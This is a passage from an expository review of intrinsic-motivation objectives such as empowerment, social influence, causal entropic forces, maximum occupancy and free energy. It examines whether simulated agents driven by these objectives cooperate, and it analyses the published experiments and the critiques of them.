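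The paper does not explain in detail why two streams are a good arrangement, but the pendulums suggest a reason. An agent whose neighbors are heading the opposite way is balanced between turning left and turning right to join them, so a slight push has a large effect. If this is correct, each agent also helps its opposing neighbors, since they are balanced against it in the same way. The benefit would be mutual, but only a by-product of each agent's pursuit of its own control. Shah and colleagues report that the flock's average empowerment is higher than that of agents that don't steer. This does not establish that every agent gains, or that any agent does better in the flock than alone.

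In the altruistic version, one agent in a flock of 100 is the "leader" and maximizes its own empowerment, while the other 99 maximize the leader's. The leader's empowerment rises. The other agents align with one another, and the leader moves against them. Judging by the ordinary flock, the 99 followers lose most of their own directional control by aligning, and they gain nothing in return under their objective. This fits the biologists' definition of altruism if loss and gain are measured in directional control. It also shows that maximizing another agent's empowerment can be bad for a group, since 99 agents give up control so that one can have more.

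### What the agents cannot foresee or sense

When an agent in these experiments chooses its actual push, it assumes that all the others will push with zero force. When it calculates its empowerment, it treats their possible pushes as random interference. It never considers that another agent might respond to what it does, so it cannot hold back in the hope that its partner will do the same, or help now to get help later. Repeated games depend on this kind of reciprocity. The stronger pendulum's dominance is therefore a result about agents that don't anticipate each other. Egoists that model their partners might cooperate more, or they might dominate more skillfully.

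The model also assumes that pushes are small enough for their effects to be roughly proportional to their size.

A more basic limitation is that designers choose the sensor. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent's empowerment depends only on its control over its own angle. If an agent also sensed its partner's angle, it would gain empowerment from being able to move its partner, which could turn indifference into an interest in control. The paper reports that the sensor matters, contrasting its divided flock with earlier agents that kept as many different views of their surroundings open as they could and gathered into an aligned flock.

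Designers face the same choice with a single agent. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in a closed arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 variables, including the ant's joints, its position and the ball's, the ant walked to the middle and stayed there. When they measured it over the ball's position alone, the ant went to the ball, which it could then kick in any direction. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they measured empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. They left out health and hunger because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment from a skill that damaged its own health.

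Ji and colleagues also scale self-empowerment to the game Crafter. Their method first learns a range of distinguishable skills, uses them to estimate how much control the agent would have in each situation, and trains the agent to seek the situations where it would have the most. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, builds shelters, and avoids or kills zombies and skeletons. It unlocks 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements without any reward from the game. The experiment is good evidence that such agents acquire resources and protect themselves, but it provides little evidence about how they would treat a potential partner, because the agent is the only learning agent in its world and the creatures it meets are enemies.

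### Rewarding influence on others

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded agents for changing what other agents do, which they called "a novel, social form of empowerment."

In their basic version, agent k receives αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward from the game, c is a reward for influence, and α and β are weights. To calculate c, the program makes two predictions of each other agent j's next action. One takes into account what k has just done, and the other averages over everything k might have done instead:

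c = Σⱼ D[p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. If j turns left or right equally often on average, but always turns left after the move k just made, then k has 1 bit of influence. Averaged over many steps, the reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions. Unlike empowerment, it therefore measures actual rather than potential influence.

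Jaques and colleagues tested this in two five-player games in which players earn a point for each apple they collect. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick them too quickly. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and players can't pick apples while cleaning. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

| What the agents learn from | Cleanup | Harvest |
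|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Game reward, with a penalty for inequality (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence on others' actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods beat the baseline in both games. The best one in each game also beat the earlier method, which requires agents to see each other's rewards. In one Cleanup run, an influencer moved only when it was going for an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view.

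In a simpler test, one agent is trapped in a box and another can either release it or eat apples, which never run out. An agent rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of runs. Its influence score rose sharply when it opened the box.

In these results, an influence reward produced help, but the reward does not distinguish helping from bullying, because an agent that chases others away also changes what they do. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another "in a non-cooperative way," and that the outcome may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two rewards. Opening the box required almost no sacrifice, because apples were unlimited.

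They argue that messages are safer because a listener that learns only from the game reward can ignore useless ones. Agents that were influenced by messages more often did earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But a speaker that misled its listeners would lose influence only because the agents met repeatedly, so repetition may be part of the reason messages helped.

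Group totals can also hide unequal rewards. In Harvest, a group can score very well because one agent never learns to pick apples, and Jaques and colleagues discarded such runs. When they trained agents on the whole group's reward in Cleanup, they found no solution worth more than 20 points in which every agent earned some reward. The influence agents still outscored the baselines when the experimenters weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared them.

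Later work has given mixed support. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined empowerment with curiosity in the same two games, using a different learning algorithm, and found no conclusive evidence that either made a difference. Heemskerk did not tune the algorithm's settings, so this is weak evidence against the idea. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) rewarded potential influence between agents' actions, so that agents would respond to what a partner does instead of relying on habits learned with one partner. This improved performance in three simulated tasks, but all three were cooperative, so every agent already needed better coordination.

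Other researchers have made the effect on rewards part of the objective. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes agents that learn to reciprocate when others raise or lower their rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose gave agents an explicit concern for others' welfare. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards and uses that model to estimate how well the others are doing. They tested these agents in versions of Cleanup and Harvest and in a third game, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever that lets others leave a room. With the best settings, the agents earned more reward as a group in all three games than agents that learned only from their own rewards. But in the most productive groups, one agent often received almost nothing.

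## Causal entropic forces and the social cooperation puzzle

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) reported that two simulated disks retrieved an object together by pulling on a string, although nobody had given them retrieval as a goal. This result is the basis of a widely publicized claim that a physics-inspired objective produces cooperation. Wissner-Gross, a physicist, and Freer, a mathematician, started from a kind of force that physicists already knew, whereas the empowerment researchers had started from an agent's control over its world.

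### From states to paths

Imagine a chain of ten links, each of which can point left or right. Only one arrangement has all ten links pointing right, which stretches the chain fully in that direction. In 252 arrangements, five links point each way and the two ends meet. If heat keeps shuffling the links, the chain spends far more time crumpled than stretched, and anyone who holds the ends apart feels a pull. No link attracts any other. The pull exists because there are more ways to be crumpled, and physicists call it an entropic force:

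F(X₀) = T ∇S(X), evaluated at X = X₀.

X is a coarse description of the system, such as the distance between the chain's ends, and X₀ is its present value. S is the entropy of the arrangements that fit the description, T is the temperature, and ∇S gives the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in entropy.

The chain's pull depends on the arrangements open to it at this moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer wanted a force that takes the future into account, so they replaced momentary arrangements with whole paths of a fixed duration τ (tau). They grouped together all the paths that start from the same present state and defined that state's causal path entropy as

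S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

This is the ordinary entropy formula with paths in place of outcomes. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) if it starts at x(0), averaged over whatever its surroundings might do in the meantime, and the integral runs over all possible paths. The natural logarithm and Boltzmann's constant k_B affect only the units. The causal entropic force then pushes the system toward states with higher causal path entropy:

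F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀.

The causal entropic force has two free parameters. The causal path temperature T_c sets how strong the force is, and the horizon τ sets how far into the future the paths extend. The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if nothing is random (since each state then has only one path), or if all positions are equivalent.

In the simulations, the randomness comes from small kicks, like those that molecules give a speck of dust, which act at regular intervals on the parts that the force can push. For each such part j, Wissner-Gross and Freer derive

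F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t),

where f_j(0) is the first random kick that j receives and T_r is the temperature of the heat source behind the kicks. The force is therefore an average of possible first kicks, in which a kick counts for more if it opens up more diverse paths. The paper suggests that an agent could estimate this by simulating many random futures with a learned model of its world.

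Some of the algebra was older. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, compared these formulas with those of a model of an elastic body that Canessa had published in 2004, and they match closely. But Canessa's entropy covers the states a system can be in, not its future paths, so the comment is mostly about who first derived such relations and has little bearing on whether looking ahead makes agents cooperate.

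In the simplest of the four simulations, the force drives a single particle to the center of a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute this to the center's distance from the walls. A row of five tiles illustrates the effect. At each step, a walker chooses at random among the possible moves, which are to stay put or step to a neighboring tile. With a horizon of two steps, it has nine equally likely paths from the middle tile, or 3.17 bits of entropy. One tile further out it has 2.97 bits, and from an end tile, where the wall removes an option, only 2.29 bits. A causal entropic force would push this walker toward the middle, most strongly from the end tiles.

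In the second simulation, the force acts on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swings the pole up and balances it, because an upright pole can easily move to any other angle. Shah and colleagues' pendulum agents also sought the upright position for the control it gave them.

### Two disks and a string

The cooperation puzzle copies a test that biologists have given to chimpanzees, rooks and elephants. Two animals must pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach. In the simulated version:

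- Two disks stand for the animals. Each is in its own compartment, along with a lightweight "handle" disk. A string connects the two handles.
- The string winds around a horizontal bar that can move up and down. A third disk, the target, rests on the bar and can slide along it. At the start, neither animal disk can reach it.
- Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that synchronized pulling moves the target with much more force than pulling from one side or at different times.
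- The two animal disks start at unequal positions. Unless they time their first pushes to match, the string gets pulled away from one of them.

A causal entropic force acted on each of the two animal disks. They first lined up their positions, then pushed down on both handles together. The target came down to the compartments, where both disks could knock it around. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, a target within reach can move in many more ways than one out of reach, so the disks increased the diversity of paths open to them by retrieving it. The two researchers believed that no simple physical process had passed such an animal test before.

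The unequal start makes this a better test of coordination, since two disks that merely drifted downward would probably have lost the string. It also distinguishes the result from cases where order appears without look-ahead. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, Andrecut (2025) simulated agents that wander at random over a grid and stop while they are touching at least two others. They gather into long chains, which connect opposite sides of the grid once agents fill about 46 percent of the tiles, compared with about 59 percent for agents scattered at random and then frozen. Andrecut calls this surprising, although a rule that stops agents when they touch makes clusters fairly likely. It would be much harder to find a simple local rule that made two disks line up first and then push together.

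### Why the disks pulled together

Wissner-Gross and Freer state that path diversity "is measured over all degrees of freedom of the system". A degree of freedom is one independent way in which something can move, such as a disk's position from left to right. The entropy in the cooperation puzzle therefore covers the possible movements of both animal disks, the handles and the target. Each animal disk's force is the slope of this single quantity with respect to that disk's own position:

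F₁ = T_c ∂S_c/∂q₁ and F₂ = T_c ∂S_c/∂q₂.

The same S_c appears in both formulas, so anything the first disk does to raise S_c raises the second disk's score by the same amount. If the first disk pinned the second in a corner, the second disk's lost paths would lower the first disk's score too. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the two disks have identical goals, not merely symmetric ones. Each disk's objective also counts the other disk's options, so it isn't egoistic. As the formulas stand, the disks' interests cannot conflict in any apparatus.

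Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the forcing of the two disks as "independent", which could suggest separate objectives. They do not define the word in their main text, so its meaning has to be inferred. The most natural reading of the general formula is that the program calculates a separate push for each disk from one shared entropy, with no command coordinating them. It may instead have simulated random kicks to only one disk at a time, which would give each disk a different score. In this apparatus both scores would presumably still rise when the target came within reach, so even then there would be little conflict between the disks' objectives.

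The apparatus also favors cooperation. Pulling from one side achieves little, so neither disk can leave the work to the other. The target isn't used up when one disk hits it, and a disk can recover afterward whatever it gives up by pulling. Two completely selfish disks that each valued access to the target would also want to pull together. Like the two robots at the heavy gate, the disks have to find the right joint action, but neither has an incentive to shirk.

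The system may still fail to find that action, because following the slope of a shared quantity can leave it stuck at a poor solution. Capdepuy's agents similarly had poor equilibria available even when both preferred the same state. The look-ahead must also be long enough. In all four simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer found interesting behavior when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and the horizon was longer than the time those dynamics take. For the cart, the force had to be strong enough to lift the pole, and the horizon had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle. For the disks, the horizon presumably has to extend until the target arrives, since otherwise pulling would appear to gain them nothing.

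Although the cooperation puzzle contains nothing to compete for, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents driven by causal entropic forces might more generally be seen as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources.

### A test with conflicting interests

To test whether causal entropic forces favor cooperation when interests diverge, an experimenter would have to change the setup so that each disk has its own score, calculated only from its own paths, and one disk's gain is sometimes the other's loss.

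A corridor of ten tiles with a movable partition would be enough for a first test. One disk is on each side, and either can push the partition. Counting the positions the disks can occupy, instead of their paths, keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Position of the partition | Both disks together | First disk alone | Second disk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tiles each | 4.64 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
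| Eight tiles and two | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |

If the disks share a score, an equal division is best, and a disk with eight tiles would give some up. If each disk counts only its own positions, both push outward, and the stronger one takes most of the corridor. The corridor and the disks are the same in both cases, so running both could show how much of the sharing comes from the shared score.

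The string puzzle could also be adapted so that the target always ends up in the left-hand compartment, where only the left-hand disk can touch it. The right-hand disk would then have no reason to pull if it counted only its own paths. It might have a reason if the target switched sides each round, the horizon covered several rounds, and the left-hand disk would stop pulling after the right-hand disk failed to pull. This alternating version would test reciprocity, which the original puzzle does not require.

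In *AutonomousAgents*, the programmers Fishberg, Wong and Huver applied a version of causal entropic forces to mazes and to checkers, where both players use the same rule. But one player's win at checkers is the other's loss, so neither can gain by cooperating. A useful test needs a game between checkers and the string puzzle, in which players can gain by cooperating but each can also gain by letting the other down.

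### Complaints about the set-up

Wissner-Gross presented the work as a way to do without goals. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he said of Entropica, the software that ran the simulations, "It actually self-determines what its own objective is".

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed in a *New Yorker* essay (reposted on the blog phymath999, 2014). They called the examples "handpicked cases" in which keeping options open happens to lead to sensible behavior. Their main target was the paper's third simulation, in which a large disk stands for an ape and a small disk in a narrow tube stands for food. The large disk knocks another small disk, the "tool", into the tube, which pushes the food out. Marcus and Davis pointed out that Wissner-Gross had set up the simulation so that the ape disk had the most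 options when it could touch the food. They added that an ape offered a grape and a cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting forever to preserve the choice.

This criticism applies to the cooperation puzzle too. The force contains no instruction to cooperate, but with the chosen masses, drag and starting positions, pulling together opens up more possible paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer state these choices openly. Because of them, though, one successful simulation can't show how often the same force would lead to cooperation in an apparatus not designed to reward it.

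Some readers also complained that an experimenter could run a simulation, see where the disks end up, and only then decide which one to label the hand, the tool or the food. That complaint seems unfair to the cooperation puzzle, because Wissner-Gross and Freer took its layout from an existing animal test. The label is still misleading, though, because hungry animals may fight over food they have pulled in, whereas the disks cannot eat their target.

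The science writer Philip Ball was more sympathetic. His *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) defended the paper as part of a long tradition in which physicists ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule. He was much more critical of a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, which compared the disks to real cooperating animals. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) noted that the simulations provide no evidence that such a force exists in nature. This doesn't matter much to someone designing an artificial agent, who can program the force in, but it matters a great deal whether the formula really produces the behavior.

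### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that it doesn't. Taken literally, the formula gives a force of zero in all four simulations. The argument is short:

1. Divide time into small steps and suppose that the next state depends only on the present one, plus noise. Mathematicians call this a Markov process. The entropy of a path is then a sum over its steps:

   S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σ ∫ q(x_t|x₀) s_t(x_t) dx_t.

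The sum runs over the later steps. q(x_t|x₀) is the probability of being at x_t at time t after starting at x₀, and s_t(x_t) is the uncertainty about the next step from there.

2. The next state is a predictable move plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance ν. For a single variable, the uncertainty is s_t = ½ ln(2πeν). The predictable move doesn't appear in this expression, because shifting a bell curve sideways doesn't make it any wider.

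3. If the noise is the same in every state, s_t is a constant and comes out of the integral. The probabilities that remain add up to 1, which leaves S = Σ s_t. The starting state x₀ has dropped out.

4. A quantity that is the same for every starting state has no slope, so the force is zero.

The random kicks in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations have the same strength everywhere, so the argument applies to them. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) also observes, in a different context, that random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about the path once the initial state is given.

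Being next to a wall does not by itself lower a walker's causal path entropy. Suppose a walker tosses a coin, steps right on heads and left on tails, and stays put if a wall is in the way. Over two tosses, it has four equally likely paths whether it starts in the middle of a long row or next to a wall. Its causal path entropy is 2 bits in both places, so nothing pushes it away from the wall. The earlier walker, on five tiles, had lower path entropy at the ends only because the wall removed one of its options and made its next move less random.

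The formula that averages first kicks gives the same result. Every path that begins with a kick to the left has an equally likely counterpart that begins with an equal kick to the right, so the two kicks cancel.

Walls could still produce a force if they absorbed the particles that hit them, because more paths would be lost near a wall. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation does assign zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, and their diagram shows the force pointing away from an excluded area. But Kappen notes that particles in the actual examples bounce off the walls elastically. A path that bounces is the mirror image of the path the particle would have taken without the wall, so no paths are lost. Kappen adds that if the walls did absorb particles, the reported behavior would result entirely from the walls.

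Treating time as continuous doesn't solve the problem, because the path entropy falls without limit as the time steps get smaller. Kappen suggests that one could instead measure how far the system's paths depart from those of some reference motion. This relative entropy does depend on the starting state and might yield a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference.

### What could have moved the disks

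The disks in the simulation did move, so the program must have applied a force to them, possibly because it estimated a slightly different quantity from the one in the formula. No program can list every path, so it has to estimate diversity from a sample, and it may end up measuring how widely the sampled paths spread. The coin-tossing walker's four paths end within a range of five tiles in the open but only three beside a wall. A force based on spread would therefore push the walker away from the wall, even though the exact path entropy is equal in both places.

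Others who have built such agents use substitutes of this kind. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) presents a later model of groups that calculates each agent's force from its own sampled paths and approximates the diversity of those paths by their spread. *Causal Entropic Forces*, on Ecosyste.ms, describes a third-party attempt to recreate the particle in a box by sampling random walks and estimating how densely their end points cluster. The programmer warns that the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably" and that the push in one illustration points the wrong way. The anonymous *Notes On Entropic Forcing* reports that the particle does settle near the center after a slight modification to the code. These two attempts are weak evidence in either direction, and neither includes the cooperation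 puzzle. Wissner-Gross and Freer's program may have relied on a similar estimate, but that is a guess.

Later researchers changed the objective itself. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent chooses its policy (its rule for acting) so as to make its paths through actions and states as varied as possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) breaks this down into a sum over future steps of

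α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t),

with later steps counting for less. The first term is the variety of the agent's actions in its current state, and the second is the uncertainty about what follows. The weights α and β set their relative importance. Because a state with few available actions limits the first term, the total can depend on where the agent is even when the noise is equal everywhere. This avoids Kappen's result, but it is a different objective, so success with it would not explain what the disks did.

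Kappen thinks partial observability may account for the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not for the particle or the cart. If the entropy leaves out some of the moving parts, the next observed state depends on more than the current observed state, so the sum over steps no longer holds and the force need not be zero. Kappen notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention that partial observability is needed.

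It would also conflict with their statement that they measure diversity over all degrees of freedom, which is what makes the disks' interests coincide. If the program left out the same parts for both disks, they would still share a score. If it scored each disk only on what that disk could observe, the disks would have separate scores, and their cooperation would be somewhat stronger evidence about egoistic agents. The apparatus would still have rewarded both for pulling together, however.

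## Groups whose members keep their future options open

In most later models of groups, each agent has its own score, computed from its own possible paths or views. These models therefore come closer than the string puzzle to testing how egoists treat one another. In an early attempt to apply causal entropy to groups, however, the agents don't maximize anything.

### Eight agents and two doors

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, asked what an observer should expect of a group if all the futures open to it are equally likely. In their example, eight agents each choose between door A and door B. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, and the observer doesn't know which door is which.

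Suppose A is the door with four. There are then five final options in all, and an observer who considers them equally likely will expect each agent to choose A with a probability of four-fifths. If B is the door with four, the probability is one-fifth. The observer thinks both cases equally likely, so the probability that exactly n of N agents choose A is

P(n) = ½ C(N,n) (4ⁿ + 4ᴺ⁻ⁿ) / 5ᴺ,

where C(N,n) is the number of ways to pick n agents out of N. All eight agents then choose the same door about 17 percent of the time. If each tossed a coin, they would do so only 0.8 percent of the time.

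The agents in this calculation don't influence one another. Their choices tend to agree because they all depend on which door has more behind it, much as the two drivers' movements depended on the same traffic light.

Mann and Garnett then let the number of options behind each door vary at random. In the simplest version, every split of the group is equally likely, so eight agents are unanimous two times in nine. An observer who has seen *a* agents choose A and *b* agents choose B should expect the next one to choose A with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). After six A's and one B, this probability is 7/9. Experimenters have found similar rules in insects, fish and people. Unanimity becomes even more likely if a door might be a dead end.

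These are an observer's inferences about a group, and they don't give its members a motive. In the 2015 published version, Mann and Garnett see "no clear reason" for individuals to "desire greater entropy".

Agents that did want to maximize the group's path entropy, and couldn't tell the doors apart, should choose independently rather than stick together. On average, half of them would pick the better door, where each has 2 bits' worth of options, which adds 8 bits to the group's path entropy however the agents divide themselves. Their choice of doors can add at most 8 more bits, and only if they all toss separate coins. In the cohesive pattern, that choice adds about 6.7. The preprint therefore appears to be mistaken in describing the cohesive pattern as the one that maximizes the group's average path entropy when the agents don't know which door is better.

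Agents can still benefit from sticking together for other reasons. If there is a threat behind one of two doors and each agent has a one-in-ten chance of noticing it, an agent that chooses alone avoids it 55 percent of the time. Eight agents avoid it about 78 percent of the time if they always follow whoever notices it and otherwise pick a door together at random. Every agent benefits because they all want to avoid the threat. Mann and Garnett acknowledge that their model doesn't cover groups with conflicting preferences. The options behind a door also never run out, so the agents don't have to share anything scarce.

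### A flock held together by sight

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, built agents that maximize the variety of their own future states, a principle they call future state maximization. Each agent is a disk moving on an endless plane. At each step, it can go straight ahead at a speed of 8, 10 or 12 disk radii, or turn 15 degrees left or right at a speed of 10. The disks exert no forces on one another and can overlap.

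An agent sees through a ring of 40 sensors, each covering 9 degrees. A sensor reads 1 if other disks fill more than half of its field and 0 otherwise, so a view is a string of 40 ones and zeros. The agent chooses its next move as follows:

1. For each of the five moves, it lists every sequence of moves that could follow, up to four steps ahead in total. This gives 156 future positions for each move.
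2. It predicts what it would see from each position, assuming that all the other agents keep going straight at a speed of 10.
3. It cuts off any sequence that leads to a collision, so views from that point on don't count.
4. It counts the different views that remain and makes the move that leads to the most. Identical views count only once.

Fifty agents following this procedure fly as a single, almost perfectly aligned flock, with an order parameter of about 0.98. Collisions are typically 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a comparison without this control, even though overlapping does not harm the disk-shaped agents. Its only effect is to cut off future views in an agent's forecast.

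The agents seek variety but end up orderly because they count future views rather than present ones. When they fly close together in the same direction, small changes of speed or heading rearrange their relative positions, and each arrangement can produce a new view.

Every member gains from the flock by this measure. An agent with nobody in sight sees 40 zeros wherever it goes, so it has only one possible view. Staying with the others gives it many more possible views and gives them something to see. This meets the outcome-based definition of cooperation, but the benefit to others is a by-product, and the agent gives up nothing to provide it. The benefit also depends heavily on the sensor, which, like the one in Capdepuy and colleagues' clustering experiment, detects only other agents.

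The flock is stable only under certain conditions. In a group of 50 agents, members break away more often when the horizon is shorter than four steps. If the agents start too far apart or facing in very different directions, they split into smaller flocks, because no agent can foresee the larger flock within its horizon. The sensors must also have a moderate resolution, because every view is unique if they are too fine and different views look the same if they are too coarse.

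Agents don't need to compute the whole search tree to behave this way. Charlesworth and Turner trained a small neural network on 10 million of their agents' decisions, and the network closely reproduced the flock. They suggest that an animal could use a similar shortcut, and that flocking might help it evade or confuse predators, although the simulation contains no predators.

### Why one flock instead of two streams

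By contrast, Shah and colleagues' egoistic agents split into two opposing streams, although their objective also rewards having many distinguishable futures. A simple geometric argument supports the paper's claim that the choice of sensor matters.

Charlesworth and Turner's agents need to keep others in view. A single disk can fill more than half of a sensor's field only if it is within about 25 radii. Two agents passing in opposite directions move apart by about 20 radii per step, so they lose sight of each other within two steps, whereas a neighbor on the same course stays visible throughout the four-step horizon.

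An agent in the empowerment flock senses only its own heading, so seeing others does not increase its empowerment. Aligned neighbors reduce its control over that heading by pulling it back on course.

The sensor may not be the whole explanation. Charlesworth and Turner's agents have no built-in tendency to align, and they can leave one another behind on an endless plane. Shah and colleagues' agents move in a space that wraps around, so the opposing streams keep meeting. Neither paper separates the two effects by swapping the sensors while keeping the physics the same.

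A cohesive flock is also weak evidence that its members are keeping their options open. In *Cohesion from Action-Dependent Perception in Decision-Based Active Matter*, Giraldo-Barreto and Holubec (2026) studied agents that try to align with their neighbors. They attribute the cohesion of such flocks to how the neighbors an agent takes into account depend on the move it is considering. In one version, agents compare the neighbors they see along each possible heading, without predicting the future.

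### Competing for room

*Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2019) describes a model in which other agents act only as obstacles. Each agent simulates many random walks from its present position while all the other agents stay frozen, and a simulated walk bounces off any agent it meets. The program then pushes the agent in the direction of the first steps that led to the most widely spread walks. Kappen's objection doesn't apply to this model because the program measures the spread of the walks.

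The resulting pattern depends on how far the imagined walks reach. The table gives the results when agents cover a tenth of the area.

| Average reach of a walk, in agent diameters | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Isolated agents, scattered at random |
| 3.2 | Short chains |
| 5.6 | Longer chains that form a labyrinth |
| 10 | Closed cells, roughly hexagonal |

Chains start to form only when the agents' walks reach about as far as the distance between agents, so sparser groups need longer walks. An agent in a chain has close neighbors on two sides but open space on the other two. Hornischer and colleagues estimate that long chains therefore leave agents more room than a disordered arrangement does.

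As the walks get longer, the mutual information between neighbors' positions rises from almost nothing and levels off once the cells are well developed. The agents are coordinating, but it's unclear whether they are cooperating. The estimate of available room is for a typical agent. Some agents, such as those where several chains meet, may have less room than they would elsewhere.

The agents' interests conflict mildly, because the area is fixed and an agent that backs away from one neighbor may crowd another. Among the models of groups in which every member maximizes its own future variety, this is the only one where members compete for something scarce. But all the agents are the same size and respond with the same strength, so none can dominate as the stronger pendulum did, and the experiment can't show whether a strong agent would leave room for a weak one.

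Andrecut's *Entropically Driven Agents* starts from this work, but its random walkers don't maximize anything. Andrecut attributes the chains they form to an attractive entropic force, because the arrangements of agents around empty tiles are most varied at about the density where the chains first span the grid. That match doesn't establish that entropy causes the clustering, since the rule that stops agents when they touch two others could explain the clustering by itself. A stopped agent can no longer move, so chains can form even when agents lose their options rather than keep them open.

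### A mouse, a cat and a pet

Proponents of the maximum occupancy principle, one of the proposed replacements for causal path entropy, describe one of their examples as altruism (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*). As before, the agent's score combines the variety of its own actions, weighted by α, with the uncertainty about the next state, weighted by β. A dead agent has neither, so the agent tries to stay alive without being told to. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also emphasizes these "life-preserving behaviors".

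In one experiment, the agent is a mouse that must visit a food source while a cat chases it. The mouse often teases the cat and leads it around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It circles in both directions about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for being alive goes clockwise 90 percent of the time. The two animals' interests conflict, but the cat is a fixed program that tends to move toward the mouse and isn't trying to preserve any options of its own. The experiment shows that an agent of this kind will manipulate another agent to keep its own paths open, but the mouse has no opportunity to cooperate.

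The example of altruism has an agent and its pet. The agent can go anywhere, and by pressing a lever in one corner it can open or close a fence that stops only the pet. The pet moves at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept α at 1 and varied β, the weight on uncertainty about the next state:

- **When β is 0,** the fence is open about half the time. The agent opens and closes it for the sake of variety in its own actions, and the pet spends most of its time on the side where it started.
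- **When β is 1,** the fence is open almost all the time, and the pet roams on both sides.

The paper concludes that the agent gives up some of its own freedom of action to give the pet more, and so becomes more "altruistic".

The agent helps because the designers included the pet's location in the agent's state. A pet in the open has nine equally likely moves, which add log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, to the uncertainty about the next state. Next to a straight stretch of closed fence, it has only six, which add 2.58 bits. Opening the fence therefore adds 0.58β bits to the agent's score for that step. The agent is like the player in the prisoner's dilemma who adds a fraction of the other player's points to its own. It gives up some variety in its actions, but its total score rises. If β is zero, what happens to the pet doesn't affect the agent's score.

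Even with a high β, the agent values the pet's unpredictability, not its freedom to get what it wants. A pet that always took the same route to its food would add no uncertainty, so the agent would gain nothing by letting it through. The agent would value a ball bouncing at random as much as a pet moving in the same way. In another experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room "noisy", so that an agent in it jumped to a random neighboring tile whatever it tried to do. Agents with a higher β spent more time there, unless they looked far enough ahead to avoid running out of food. By the same reasoning, an agent with a high β could gain by making another agent's movements more random, even if this gave the other agent less control.

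Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also note that a negative β would make the objective approximate empowerment, because the agent would prefer predictable outcomes. They did not test a negative β with the pet, but it would presumably give the agent a reason to keep the fence closed.

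## Free-energy minimization and the preferences built into it

The third family of objectives is free-energy minimization. An agent with this objective tries to keep its observations unsurprising, unlike one that values variety. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the idea to explain how brains work, and the resulting account of perception and action is called active inference. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written with Thornton and Clark, he sums it up as "avoid surprises and you will last longer." Other agents are often the hardest part of the world to predict, so this objective might give an agent a reason to cooperate with them, control them or avoid them.

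### Surprise and variational free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigns to it. An observation with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits.

Suppose a robot is waiting behind a door, and the corridor outside is either busy or clear. In the robot's model, the corridor is busy with probability 1/4. The probability of hearing noise is 3/4 if the corridor is busy and 1/4 if it is clear. The overall probability of noise is therefore 3/8, so noise carries 1.42 bits of surprise and silence carries 0.68.

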